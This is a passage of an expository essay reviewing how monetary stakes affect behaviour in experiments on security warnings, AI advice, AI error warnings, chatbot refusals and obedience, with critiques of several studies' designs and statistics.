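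The questions were well known for misleading people. In one, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of healthy women test positive. Participants had to estimate the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. The answer is about 8%, because there are so many more healthy women that most positive results come from them, but people usually guess far too high. The same reasoning applies to a security alert about a rare attack.

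Students spent about 40% longer on the questions when $130 was at stake, so the money did make them try harder. The normal bonus had no effect on response times compared with no bonus. In five of the six tasks, the error rate with $130 at stake was statistically indistinguishable from the rate with the normal bonus. It improved modestly in the sixth, a test of questions with a tempting wrong answer that a second look is often enough to catch. Even with $130 at stake, between 40% and 90% of answers were wrong, depending on the task. The 68 researchers asked to predict the results had expected performance to rise by an average of 25% at each step up in pay.

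In one of these tasks, rewording the problem improved performance much more than money did. Participants had to decide which cards to turn over to check whether a rule held. In Gneezy's summary, about 20% solved it when the rule was abstract and about 60% when it was about the drinking age in a bar, and pay level made little difference. If users misunderstand a warning, rewriting it may help more than raising the stakes, and a large bonus in a study will not hide the misunderstanding.

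Effort can also make performance worse. Camerer and Hogarth describe an experiment in which people predicted which students had won honours and could use a formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants mostly followed the formula and got 66% right, while those who earned 10 cents per correct prediction tended to abandon it and got 63% right. Similarly, a participant with a bonus at stake might second-guess a warning system that is more reliable than she is.

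Small payments can cause a different problem by making people perform worse than they would with no performance pay. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) gave students in Israel questions from an IQ test. On top of a participation fee, students earned nothing, 0.1 shekels, 1 shekel or 3 shekels per correct answer. Those on 0.1 shekels, about 3 US cents at the time, did worst, and significantly worse than those with no performance pay. Students on the two higher rates did best, with almost identical results. In a reanalysis quoted by the blog Decision Science News, the median student answered 24 questions correctly at 0.1 shekels and 37 at 1 shekel, though scores could differ much more than that between students on the same rate.

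One explanation is that people take a tiny payment as a sign that the task is unimportant. This would be a problem in a study of warnings, which are meant to make people take something seriously. Still, participants in the 50-cent experiment made fewer errors with a gain of 2.5 cents per message than with no bonus, so a payment of this size does not always backfire. The students may have found the IQ questions interesting enough to try hard without pay. Clicking through dialogs is duller, so participants had less enthusiasm for the money to displace.

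### What people say they would do

Participants in a study with imaginary stakes may also want to make a good impression. Camerer and Hogarth report an experiment in which 31% of people said they would buy a product such as a juicer or a calculator, but only 9% bought it when the offer was real. Gneezy cites a meta-analysis of 28 studies of willingness to pay that found a smaller gap, with a median ratio of imaginary to real amounts of 1.35. He also describes an experiment in which people who were "definitely sure" they would buy something did not differ detectably from real buyers. So asking participants how certain they are may remove some of the exaggeration.

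Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people with nothing to lose present themselves as more generous and more willing to take risks than they are. If so, people would take more risks in an imaginary lottery than in a real one. With a warning, however, the careful answer usually makes the better impression. A participant who reads that her computer is at risk may say that she would stop, and then click through the same warning at home because she wants to open the file. Researchers therefore cannot use the lottery results to predict which way imaginary stakes will distort a study of warnings.

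### Whether researchers should always pay

The usual defence of paying participants comes from Vernon Smith, a founder of experimental economics. In 1976, he accepted that people in simple tasks can often play a role well enough without monetary rewards, but warned that the values they imagine are likely to be weak and erratic. Participants have little reason to put effort into thinking if a wrong answer loses them no money. Paying participants became a strict convention. According to Gneezy, one early textbook called the failure to use meaningful financial rewards a "fatal error", and the journal *Experimental Economics* still considers only experiments with incentives.

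Some evidence supports the convention. Smith and James Walker reviewed 31 studies in 1993 and found that higher rewards brought behaviour closer to theoretical predictions and made it less variable. Less variation is useful even if the average stays the same, because researchers need fewer participants to detect a difference between two warnings.

Gneezy thinks paying participants should remain standard practice in experimental economics but that journals should stop requiring it. His reasons include that money sometimes has no effect or backfires, and that participants find some payment rules hard to understand. In one experiment he describes, researchers used a rule designed to reward honest reports of beliefs. When participants received detailed information about the rule, more than 40% of reports were wrong, and participants were most truthful when the researchers withheld the numbers.

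He also argues that real money is more likely to change the size of an effect than its direction. On this view, imaginary stakes may be enough to predict which warnings work better than others, but not how well each one works. This is a plausible default, but a risky one for attention-grabbing warnings, whose advantage may depend on what is at stake.

### Money that was never theirs

Even Holt and Laury's highest-stakes lottery could not leave anyone poorer than when they arrived. Participants had to give up their first-round winnings, at most $3.85, to play for large cash prizes, but the lowest payoff in the 90-times lottery was $9. In the 50-cent experiment, participants had also only just gained the bonus, and they never held it.

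People may guard money earned in a study less closely than their own. Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson (1990) found that a recent gain can make people more willing to gamble. They called this the house-money effect, after gamblers who treat their winnings as the casino's money. A participant who has earned 30 cents by clicking for two minutes may see a reset as the end of a lucky run, whereas if someone wiped her disk, she would lose things she already thought of as hers.

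Thaler and Johnson also found that earlier losses can make people more cautious, but that they are especially drawn to gambles that offer a chance to break even. After a reset, a participant may read more carefully because she disliked losing money, or click faster because she wants her 30 cents back. A study that lets people rebuild the bonus mixes these two reactions.

Small losses do affect behaviour. Gneezy mentions a 1966 experiment by Tversky and Ward Edwards in which paying five cents for a correct prediction, or charging five cents for a wrong one, was enough to move choices towards the best strategy. But we can't tell from this result whether people would have been more careful with their own money. To find out, a researcher could give one group its money a week in advance and let another earn the same amount during the session, then compare how carefully the two groups protect it.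 The shoppers in the Spanish laboratory were somewhere in between, because they received a budget at the start but had no time to get used to owning it.

Taking participants' own money would be even more realistic, but most ethics committees would be reluctant to allow it. Gneezy lists studying losses as one reason to use imaginary stakes.

### Doubts about the penalty

A threatened loss can influence a participant only if she thinks it might happen. In the break-even calculation for the reset bonus, if she thinks there is a probability *q* that her pay depends on her clicks, and that otherwise everyone will receive the same amount, each gain and loss is worth only *q* times its stated value to her. The break-even probability stays at *g*/(*g* + *B*), because *q* cancels out, but she has less reason to read the dialogs. After three practice dialogs on the 2.5-cent bonus, reading instead of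 accepting blindly was worth about 1.9 cents. If *q* is one half, it is worth about 0.9 cents, as if the researchers had halved the bonus.

She might instead trust the promise of gains but doubt that the researchers would take the money away. Then only the loss shrinks, and the break-even probability becomes *g*/(*g* + *qB*). With a gain of 2.5 cents, a balance of 25 cents and *q* equal to one half, this probability rises from 9% to 17%, so she has reason to take greater risks.

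Mild doubt may not matter much in practice, since people often respond more to the presence of a payment than to its size.

Experimental economists try to prevent such doubts by banning lies to participants. Researchers may withhold their hypothesis but may not say anything false. Smith's main reason was moral, but he also argued that participants who expect lies have no reason to believe what the instructions say about pay. Gneezy considers the harm to other researchers the strongest argument for the rule. A participant who learns that one study misled her may distrust the next one, even if its instructions are true.

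Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008) directly tested whether deceiving participants affects their response to later studies. They deceived some participants, told them so afterwards and invited everyone to a later study. Significantly fewer of the deceived participants came back, and many of those who did behaved differently. In an earlier review, Ortmann and Hertwig (2002) concluded that people who have been deceived become suspicious, and that the suspicion probably affects the decisions of a fair number of them. But they found little evidence that a laboratory's reputation for deception has the same effect on people who have not been deceived themselves.

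Participants can become suspicious even when nobody has lied. In the dictator game, one person decides how much of a sum of money to share with a stranger. Gneezy describes a version with such strict anonymity that some participants apparently doubted whether the stranger existed, and this affected how much they gave. These experiments did not measure responses to warnings, so it is harder to say how much less careful people become when they doubt a penalty.

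Gneezy argues that the ban on deception makes less sense online. Crowd workers take part in studies from many fields, including psychology, where researchers may deceive participants if they have no feasible alternative and explain the deception afterwards. Workers can't be expected to know which rules apply to which study, so an economist who never lies may get little credit for it. He would keep the full ban in physical laboratories, but online he would prohibit outright lies and tolerate some other forms of deception. He also likes the idea of an online platform with strict rules that all its participants know.

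Studies of people and AI may add to the distrust, because people who have learned to doubt the AI in a study may also doubt the bonus. *The AI that wasn't* (Collins, 2025), a draft essay on deception in this field, describes researchers who told participants that a model was 85% accurate although it was right in only 66.5% of test cases. In other experiments, the researchers wrote the "AI" answers themselves. Collins suspects that many participants don't believe in such systems.

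If online participants are already sceptical, researchers whose study depends on a threatened loss need to do more to make the threat believable. Enke and colleagues chose their Nairobi laboratory partly because it has a strict no-deception rule. They stressed in written and spoken instructions that everything would happen as described, and used a screen just before the main task to remind students how much they could earn. Without such precautions, students might not have believed that they could earn more than a month's income from a few puzzles.

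### The bonus that few people collected

In the 50-cent experiment, Busse and colleagues told participants that the bonus would depend on their performance, then offered everyone the full amount. This broke the economists' rule. It would also break Gneezy's looser rule for online studies, because the statement about pay was false. Gneezy asks whether it is unethical to tell participants that they won $10 on a coin toss when nobody tossed a coin. The deception in the 50-cent experiment was also meant to be generous, since nobody was supposed to get less than the announced rules would have paid.

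The threat seems to have had some effect during the experiment. Of the 784 participants with a bonus who answered a question about it, 46% said it had made them much more attentive and 41% a little more attentive. The first group finished with an average of 42.6 cents on the counter, compared with 37.3 cents for those who answered "a little" and 38.5 cents for those who answered "no". However, these answers are only indirect evidence of belief, because people can care about a falling counter without being sure that it affects their pay.

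Only 12% of workers later collected the bonus through the separate task, which was open for two weeks. If the rate was about the same in the groups with a bonus, participants in those groups received an average of 6 cents. Their average balance at the end of the experiment was about 40 cents, so they would have earned more if the researchers had followed the rules they announced.

The procedure also halved most workers' total pay. Busse and colleagues had intended everyone to receive $1, as in the original study, but advertised only 50 cents to hide the guaranteed bonus. The session took about six minutes on average, so workers who never collected the second payment earned about $5 an hour instead of $10. Someone who finished with 50 cents on the counter and missed the second task may well have concluded that researchers don't pay the bonuses they promise. The economists' rule is meant to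 prevent this kind of harm to later studies.

Busse and colleagues advise against repeating the procedure and recommend paying the bonus directly. Sending the money automatically after the last participant finishes would keep the secret without a second task, but the instructions would still be false.

Researchers can avoid deception by paying participants what they earned. The average balance was about 40 cents, so participants would have received about 10 cents less than the full bonus on average, and a higher base payment could have made up the difference. Pay would still have been unequal, which Busse and colleagues wanted to avoid. A researcher could reduce the inequality by announcing in advance that half the participants, chosen at random, will receive the bonus on their counter and the rest will receive the full 50 cents whatever they do. Each mistake would then cost half as much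 on average, but participants would have no reason to doubt the instructions.

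## Do monetary stakes change how people treat AI advice, warnings and refusals?

When a wrong answer will cost participants money, they may check AI advice more carefully, or they may rely on it because they trust it more than their own guesses. Paid experiments have found both reactions.

### When people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could decline to answer any question. Some could also ask an AI model for advice, and the researchers chose the questions and the model so that this advice was nearly always wrong.

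In the first two experiments, answers did not affect pay. People without AI said "I don't know", or something equivalent, to 36% of the questions in one experiment and 44% in the other. Among people who could ask the AI, the figures were 6% and 3%.

The other three experiments put money at stake for about half of the participants. These participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In Study 2, the researchers stated this rule once, before the questions, and asked everyone to rate their confidence after each answer. In Study 3, they repeated the rule on every question and dropped the confidence ratings. Study 4 was the same as Study 3, except that the AI's advice appeared automatically.

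| | Study 2, no money | Study 2, money | Study 3, no money | Study 3, money | Study 4, no money | Study 4, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", without AI | 17% | 21% | 32% | 41% | 35% | 39% |
| "I don't know", with AI | 1% | 2% | 2% | 8% | 1% | 7% |
| Correct, without AI | 28% | 33% | 28% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Correct, with AI | 10% | 17% | 11% | 16% | 7% | 14% |
| Requests for advice, out of six | 5.44 | 4.93 | 5.27 | 4.53 | – | – |

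Money had no detectable effect on "I don't know" answers in Study 2. In Study 3, it increased them by 6 percentage points among people with AI and by 9 points among those without. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would have less effect when AI was available, but the difference was not significant in any of the three experiments. The AI had a much larger effect than the money. Even with a reminder on every question, people with AI declined to answer only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without it.

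Money did improve accuracy among people with AI in all three experiments. The advice came from the same pool whether or not money was at stake, so they had probably become less willing to follow it. In Studies 2 and 3, they also asked for it less often. Their wrong answers in Study 3 fell from about 87% of questions to 76%, and correct answers and "I don't know" each made up about half of the difference. (One sentence in the paper's account of Study 4 places the gain in accuracy among people *without* AI, but the figures place it among those with AI.)

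The payment rule helps explain why so few people with AI said "I don't know". Answering pays, on average, if the chance of being right is above 50%. In Study 2, participants with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. Someone who takes that as her chance of being right expects to earn 4.7 cents by answering and nothing by declining. But under the announced rule, this group lost an average of about 6 cents per question. As with the puzzles in Nairobi, money does little to correct errors that people don't suspect they are making.

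The behaviour of people without AI is harder to explain. With money at stake, their average confidence was 37.7, yet they answered 79% of the questions. They may not have taken the losses seriously. Six wrong answers would have cost 60 cents, more than the base payment of £0.30. A participant who assumed the researchers would never cut her base payment could guess freely until she had earned something.

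Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's reliance on the AI cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants did not know which model they were using. When the researchers put the same questions to three more capable models, including GPT-5.5, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Someone used to those models could reasonably have expected good advice. So the experiments are better evidence of how people treat an AI they have reason to trust than of how they treat one they know is faulty.

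### Stakes that people keep in mind

Among people with AI, monetary stakes increased "I don't know" answers by 0.4 percentage points in Study 2 and by 6.2 points in Study 3. The difference is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. Greater salience could explain it, meaning that people in Study 3 had the stakes in mind more when they made decisions.

However, the researchers changed two things at once after Study 2. They added the reminders because they suspected that participants had forgotten the payment rule, and they removed the confidence ratings because they suspected that asking for them had encouraged guessing. Comparing the two experiments therefore cannot separate the effects of these changes.

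Participants with no money at stake never saw the reminders, yet their "I don't know" answers without AI rose from 17% in Study 2 to 32% in Study 3. The most likely cause is that Study 3 dropped the ratings, although the two studies also used different people. If the ratings encouraged guessing, they could have hidden an effect of money in Study 2, and the reminders in Study 3 might have added nothing. Alternatively, the ratings may have changed the overall level of guessing while the reminders made the money matter. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test reminders with ratings, and a single announcement without ratings. Study 4 doesn't help because it kept both changes.

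Studies with similar sums at stake can differ greatly in how noticeable the stakes are. Participants in the 50-cent experiment watched their balance disappear, while the shoppers in the Spanish laboratory learned only at the end whether they had lost anything. Outside a study, someone who asks a chatbot how to fill in a tax form sees no running total of the fines she is risking. Her situation may be more like that of participants in Study 2, even though Study 3 is a better test of whether money can affect behaviour at all.

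A reminder of the stakes on every question is also close to a warning, since it tells people just before they answer that a mistake will cost them. If every participant in a study sees these reminders, an AI warning may appear useless compared with no warning because the reminders have already made people careful. A researcher could test for this by giving some participants a reminder with no money attached, such as a line saying that a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

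### Pay framed as a loss

People tend to react more strongly to losing money than to missing out on the same amount, which is known as loss aversion. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, used it to put pressure on Mechanical Turk workers, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The workers gave a first judgement, saw the AI's prediction and then gave a final one. Some believed their pay was fixed. The others read that they had a potential bonus, which each error would reduce. For half of the 16 reviews, the bonus was $2 and each error cost 80 cents. For the other half, it was $1 and each error cost 10 cents. Every worker actually received the same $10, so the risk was fictitious, as in the 50-cent experiment.

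Final accuracy was 48% on fixed pay and 49% with the threatened losses, while random guessing would have given 50%. People switched their answers after seeing the AI's prediction in 16.3% of decisions with the threatened losses, up from 11.6% on fixed pay. Following the AI more often would not improve accuracy, because the researchers had chosen the reviews so that it was wrong about half of them. The subtitle of the paper's first version nevertheless states that performance pressure improves AI-assisted decision making.

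The claim of improvement comes from two narrower measures: how often people switched to correct advice when they had the chance, and how often they kept a correct judgement when the AI disagreed. On the 80-cent reviews, workers did better on the first measure than those on fixed pay, and about the same on the second. On the 10-cent reviews, they did worse on the second measure. All these effects are tiny, about 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1. A difference that small would not normally be statistically significant among the experiment's 85 workers. Haduong and Smith presumably counted each decision as a separate observation, although decisions by the same person are not independent.

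Workers could also easily lose the entire high-stakes bonus. Each error cost 80 cents, so three errors used up the $2 and further errors cost nothing. Someone guessing at random has an 86% chance of making at least three errors in eight reviews. Workers received no feedback, so they could not know when they had lost the whole bonus, but anyone who found the task hopeless might have suspected it.

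In a second experiment, with 76 workers, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its prediction. The advantage of the 80-cent reviews was no longer significant. On the 10-cent reviews, workers facing losses again gave up correct judgements more often than those on fixed pay, and accuracy was about 49% in both groups.

Money made these workers follow the AI more, whereas it made people answering film questions ask for advice less. The tasks may explain the difference. People could try to remember a film they had seen, and say "I don't know" if they failed. The workers had to choose an answer, and they were so bad at spotting fake reviews that following the AI may have seemed the only thing worth trying.

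### Paying people to decide for themselves

Thinking takes effort, and Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, use a simple model to show when accepting AI advice saves more effort than it costs in errors. Suppose a correct answer earns *r*, a wrong one costs *l*, and working out the answer takes effort worth *e*. The AI is right with probability *a*, and the person would be right on her own with probability *h*. Accepting the advice is worth *ar* − (1 − *a*)*l* on average. Working out the answer is worth *hr* − (1 − *h*)*l* − *e*. Accepting is therefore at least as good whenever

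*a* ≥ *h* − *e*/(*r* + *l*).

If a correct answer earns 6 pence, an error costs nothing and the effort is worth 1 penny, the last term is about 17 percentage points. A person who would be right 80% of the time should then accept advice from an AI that is right only 63% of the time. If a correct answer earns 60 pence, the term shrinks to less than 2 points. So small payments should make people rely on AI more than they would if the decision were important. But this holds only if people know how much is at stake and can judge how accurate they and the AI are. The participants who answered film questions were badly wrong about the AI's accuracy.

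Holstein and colleagues kept the maximum pay at £1.80 and changed what participants had to do to earn it, so they did not test larger stakes. Participants had five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and a rough indication of its confidence. They could accept the answer or go to another screen and choose one themselves.

One group of 60 earned 6 pence for any correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence, plus another 3 if they had chosen the answer themselves. A third group earned 3 pence, plus another 6 if they had chosen the answer themselves on an image where the AI was not confident.

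| | No extra pay | Extra pay on every image | Extra pay when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Chose for themselves but gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI usually beats people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
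| Average number of images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Extra pay greatly reduced acceptance of the AI's answers, but part of the reduction was only apparent because some participants moved to the other screen and copied what the AI had just told them. One explained that even if the AI was right, they would "solve the task myself in order to receive the bonus". People with no extra pay also sometimes ended up with the AI's answer, presumably because they agreed with it, so the rise from 17% to 45% is a better guide to how much copying was for the money than the full 45%.

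Holstein and colleagues report the small differences in overall accuracy as highly significant, but their statistics don't fit the size of the experiment. The third group's gain was 0.09 standard deviations, which with 60 people per group gives a *t* statistic of about 0.5, not the 5.04 they report. Their method of weighting participants seems to have treated a small sample as a very large one. After a correction, the drop in acceptance would still be significant, but the differences in overall accuracy would not. Even the 7-point gain on images where people usually beat the AI would probably fall short.

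The third group was the most accurate, but it also worked more slowly and got the fewest images right. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives about 15 correct answers per person, compared with 16 in the group with no extra pay and 17 in the group with extra pay on every image.

A study of warnings could have a similar problem if researchers paid people to decline flagged actions, because participants would probably decline more of them whether or not the warnings were justified.

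### Advice on a choice with no right answer

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person, and some received no advice. On average, they chose to give £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of these differences was significant, although participants rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers.

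According to the paper's full title, neither kind of advice changes behaviour, which is a stronger claim than the data support. Calculated from the reported statistics, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of ChatGPT compared with no advice runs from about £10 less to £1 more. The stake was also smaller than it sounds. About 420 people made a decision, so if there was only one prize, each decision was worth an average of 23 pence.

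Everyone in the experiment chose under the same lottery, so the results don't show whether real money made advice more or less influential. If people present themselves as more generous when the money is imaginary, as Camerer and Hogarth suggest, participants in an unpaid version might have promised more from the start, so an adviser who encouraged donations would have had less room to change their minds.

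Maier and colleagues also told participants that the study involved no deception, but only 64% of those who talked to a human adviser believed that the adviser was human. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that a similar assurance will convince participants that a threatened loss is real.

### Warnings that AI can be wrong

In Holstein's model, a warning about AI errors lowers a person's estimate of the AI's accuracy, while a larger stake makes effort matter less. A warning can therefore work without money at stake if people can easily check the advice once they doubt it.

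*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) used a task of this kind. Participants imagined that they were doctors and classified pictures of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI system recommended an answer for each of the first 60 pictures. Ten of its recommendations were wrong, all for the same type of picture, in which one colour outnumbered the other by 60 to 40. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

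In one experiment, 198 people each received a flat £1.29. About half read that AI systems "can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations", and the others read only that such systems can reduce human error. On pictures the AI got wrong, the warned group made errors about 17% of the time and the unwarned group about 30%. After the AI was removed, the error rates on pictures of the same type were about 14% and 28%, so the warning also made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. The two groups did about equally well on pictures the AI got right, so the warning hadn't simply made people reject whatever the AI recommended.

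An earlier experiment with 175 students compared two ways of describing the same AI. Students who read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of the misleading pictures, compared with 20% for those who read that 80% were correct and 29% for those who read neither. The difference between the first two groups was not significant, although Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy. The "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group with no information, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. In a third experiment, people who had the AI and a warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

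So people on flat pay can respond to a warning, at least when the right answer is in front of them.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, got a different result with 186 medical students. The students read three patient descriptions and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then read feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued that the other diagnosis was correct. After reading it, they could change their answer. Some also saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed 15.3% of their diagnoses without the warning and 15.9% with it.

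The researchers had deliberately made each case fit both diagnoses, so whether a student changed her mind did not show whether she was right. Students were warned to check the information, but the cases gave them no way to tell which diagnosis was right. Participants in Vicente and Matute's study could check the advice they received just by looking at the colours.

The low starting rate also left little room for improvement. If the warning had prevented a third of the changes in diagnosis, the rate would have fallen by only 5 percentage points, which is hard to detect in a trial of this size. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.46 to 2.59. From a starting rate of 15.3%, that corresponds to roughly 8% to 32% of diagnoses changing. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already gave ChatGPT's advice so little weight that a warning couldn't reduce it much further. If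 so, the trial provides little evidence about how warnings affect the people they are supposed to help, those who trust AI too much.

None of these experiments varied both the warning and the money at stake. To test whether stakes change how well an AI warning works, a study would need at least four groups, one for each combination of warning or no warning and bonus or no bonus. A bonus could make the warning look more effective, because people would have a reason to act on it, or less effective, because they would check the advice even without it. In the 50-cent experiment, money did not seem to change the swipe dialog's advantage over the plain one, but participants had to respond to either dialog before they could continue. Small print beside a chatbot's answer is much easier to ignore, so a bonus that makes people look around the screen could make more difference to how well it works.

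### Refusals in role play

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to rate chatbot responses, including several kinds of refusal. Participants chose topics from a list, then read prewritten requests and imagined having a given motive for each. One request was for classic jokes. In the harmless version, participants imagined being a humorist collecting them for a coffee-table book, and in the harmful version they imagined wanting to use them to offend people. They then read a prepared response and rated qualities such as how helpful and how frustrating it was.

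People preferred full answers and reacted worst to flat refusals. The best-received alternative to a full answer was what the researchers call partial compliance, a vague, general response with no mention that anything was left out. Partial compliance reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Whether a response matched people's expectations had a large effect on their ratings, while the motive they were asked to imagine made almost no difference.

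Participants earned $12 an hour whatever the chatbot did. A participant who did not receive the jokes she requested lost nothing, because she was not really publishing a coffee-table book. She also couldn't rephrase the request or try another chatbot, since each exchange ended with the prepared response. Her frustration rating is partly a guess about how a person with the assigned motive would feel, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they could not confirm that people stayed in their roles. Ratings can also differ from what people actually do, as in the donation experiment.

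When a system partially complies, a participant who doesn't need the jokes may be content with a vague answer. A real user might keep asking until she gets what she wants, or she might not notice that the system has held something back, and so not know to rephrase the request or go elsewhere. High ratings could reflect either a considerate refusal or one that people failed to recognise.

### Obeying a rule at a price

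In an experiment on obedience, *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) gave 977 people in the United States a financial reason to break a rule. Each participant saw 20 coins on a screen, each worth 10 cents. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a button, and she kept whatever was left. The instructions included a rule to press the button only after a minus sign on the screen changed to a plus, which happened after 12 seconds. Someone who pressed at once could earn $2, while someone who followed the rule could earn at most 80 cents.

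Breaking the rule carried no penalty and harmed nobody. Still, 64.3% of people followed it when they read that ChatGPT had chosen it, and 63.9% when they read that another participant had. With about 490 people in each group, the experiment can rule out a difference of more than about 6 percentage points.

It is less certain that people were obeying ChatGPT. The researchers had put the rule in the instructions, so participants may have felt that the researchers wanted them to follow it, whoever had chosen it. In earlier experiments of this type, the experimenter usually set the rule, and about 50% to 65% of people obeyed. The rule also differs from a refusal because anyone could break it by pressing a button, which makes it closer to a warning or to the permission prompts of AI agents that act on a user's computer.

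If six in ten people will give up about a dollar to follow a pointless rule, some of the compliance in paid studies of warnings is probably obedience to the instructions. In the 50-cent experiment, for example, some participants may have declined unsigned messages only because the instructions told them to. Comparing paid participants with an unpaid group can isolate the effect of the bonus, but the study will still overestimate compliance at home if people there have no such instructions. Researchers could estimate this obedience by adding an arbitrary instruction, like the one in Suri's task, to a study of warnings and counting how many participants pay to follow it.

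Suri and colleagues offered everyone the same 10 cents per coin, so their experiment can't show how quickly obedience falls as people have to give up more money to obey. It would be useful to know how stakes affect responses to refusals too, because people may accept a refusal that causes a minor inconvenience but resist one that stops them from finishing their work.

### Why stakes for refusals are harder to simulate

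A researcher can impose a loss on participants who click through a warning, but a refusal matters only to participants who want what the system has withheld. Suppose an answer is worth *v* to a participant, and another attempt would succeed with probability *s* and take effort worth *c*. Trying again is worthwhile if *sv* is greater than *c*. If she receives flat pay and doesn't need the answer, *v* is about zero, so her best choice is to give up however the refusal is worded.

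A researcher can create a need for an AI system's help by paying participants for a finished product. For example, participants could earn $2 for writing a short report with a chatbot that declines to help with one necessary part. The researcher could then count how many people rephrase the request, write the part themselves or give up, and see how those numbers change when the report is worth $10. None of the experiments above measured what people do after an AI system refuses a request, or varied how much they needed its help.

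Offering $2 for the report would itself distort how participants behave. They would see that the researcher wants the report, and they may take this as permission to get around the refusal. It would also be hard to observe when participants use other sources, because one can open another chatbot on her phone and the researcher will see only a pause. Marcoccia and colleagues similarly did not record whether people who rejected the AI's advice had looked up the answer somewhere else.

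The harm is harder still to represent. Many security warnings are about harm to the person who sees them, so a deduction from a participant's bonus is a reasonable substitute. But AI systems often refuse requests in order to protect somebody else, such as the target of a scam. If the participant gets past the refusal and loses 50 cents, the loss falls on her instead of the person who would have been harmed. Reducing a donation to charity or another participant's pay would be closer to the real situation. But then the result would also depend on how much she cares about the charity or the stranger, and on whether she believes the loss is real.

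Researchers also can't ask participants to obtain instructions for a real scam. If they use only harmless requests, every refusal is a mistake, and a participant who gets around one has arguably done the right thing. The study would show how persistent people are when they have a legitimate purpose, but not whether they stop when a refusal is justified. A game with invented dangers could include both justified and mistaken refusals. For example, a chatbot could hold recipes for imaginary potions, refuse to share those that would reduce another player's earnings, and also refuse some harmless ones by mistake. The researcher would know which refusals were justified, but participants would have no experience of potions to help them judge, whereas real users usually know why they want an answer.

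## How well do laboratory results match what people do outside?

Browser warnings offer the best comparison, because researchers have tested them in laboratories and browser makers can count how people respond to them at home. Most of the evidence concerns certificate warnings, which a browser shows when it cannot confirm a website's identity. The cause may be an attacker intercepting the connection or a harmless mistake by the site's owner, and the browser usually can't distinguish between the two. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that people override.

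### Other people's accounts and their own

In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues paid 67 customers of one bank $25 each to do some online banking in a Harvard classroom building. Twenty-eight logged in to their own accounts. The other 39 played a doctor and used accounts the researchers had set up.

The signs of an attack became more obvious as the session went on. First, the researchers removed the browser's indicators of a secure connection, and every participant still entered a password. Then they removed the picture customers had chosen to recognise the bank's real login page. Of the 25 people who reached this point with their own accounts, 23 entered their passwords. Finally, the researchers replaced the login page with the certificate warning from Internet Explorer 7.

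*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports that 53% of 57 participants clicked through this warning, but only 36% of those using their own accounts did. These figures imply that between 63% and 69% of the role players clicked through. The difference of about 30 percentage points is roughly twice the effect of the bonus in the 50-cent experiment. The tasks were very different, but this is good evidence that people take more care when they have something of their own to protect.

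Even the people with their own accounts were in an unusual situation. They were using a university's computer, and a researcher had asked them to log in and was waiting for them to finish, whereas customers at home log in with nobody waiting. Patrick argues in *Commentary on new usable security research* that the study overestimates how often people ignore security indicators in real life because it neglects the psychology of taking part in research.

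Some cautious people also never took part. Three refused to sign the consent form because they worried about revealing their banking data. Five others said they had forgotten their passwords or the answers to their security questions, though Schechter and colleagues could not rule out that some of them said this to protect their privacy. The European online experiment may have lost cautious people in the same way when one of its warnings mentioned a virus.

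### Click-through rates side by side

In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) asked 409 people online what they would do if they saw a certificate warning, and fewer than half said they would continue to the website. They then watched 100 people look up information in a laboratory. When a certificate warning appeared before a participant's bank website, 55% to 90% continued, depending on the browser. The two groups were different people, but the contrast fits the suspicion that people imagining a warning describe themselves as more careful than they are.

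Sotirakopoulos and colleagues (2011) repeated the laboratory study with a more representative group and let participants use the browser they preferred. Click-through rates were again high. But according to a summary by LERSSE, their research group at the University of British Columbia, what participants did in the laboratory differed strongly from what they said they would do in everyday life. Participants attributed the difference to the laboratory and the security it offered. More than 40% said the setting influenced them to click through, either because they felt safe or because they wanted to complete the task.

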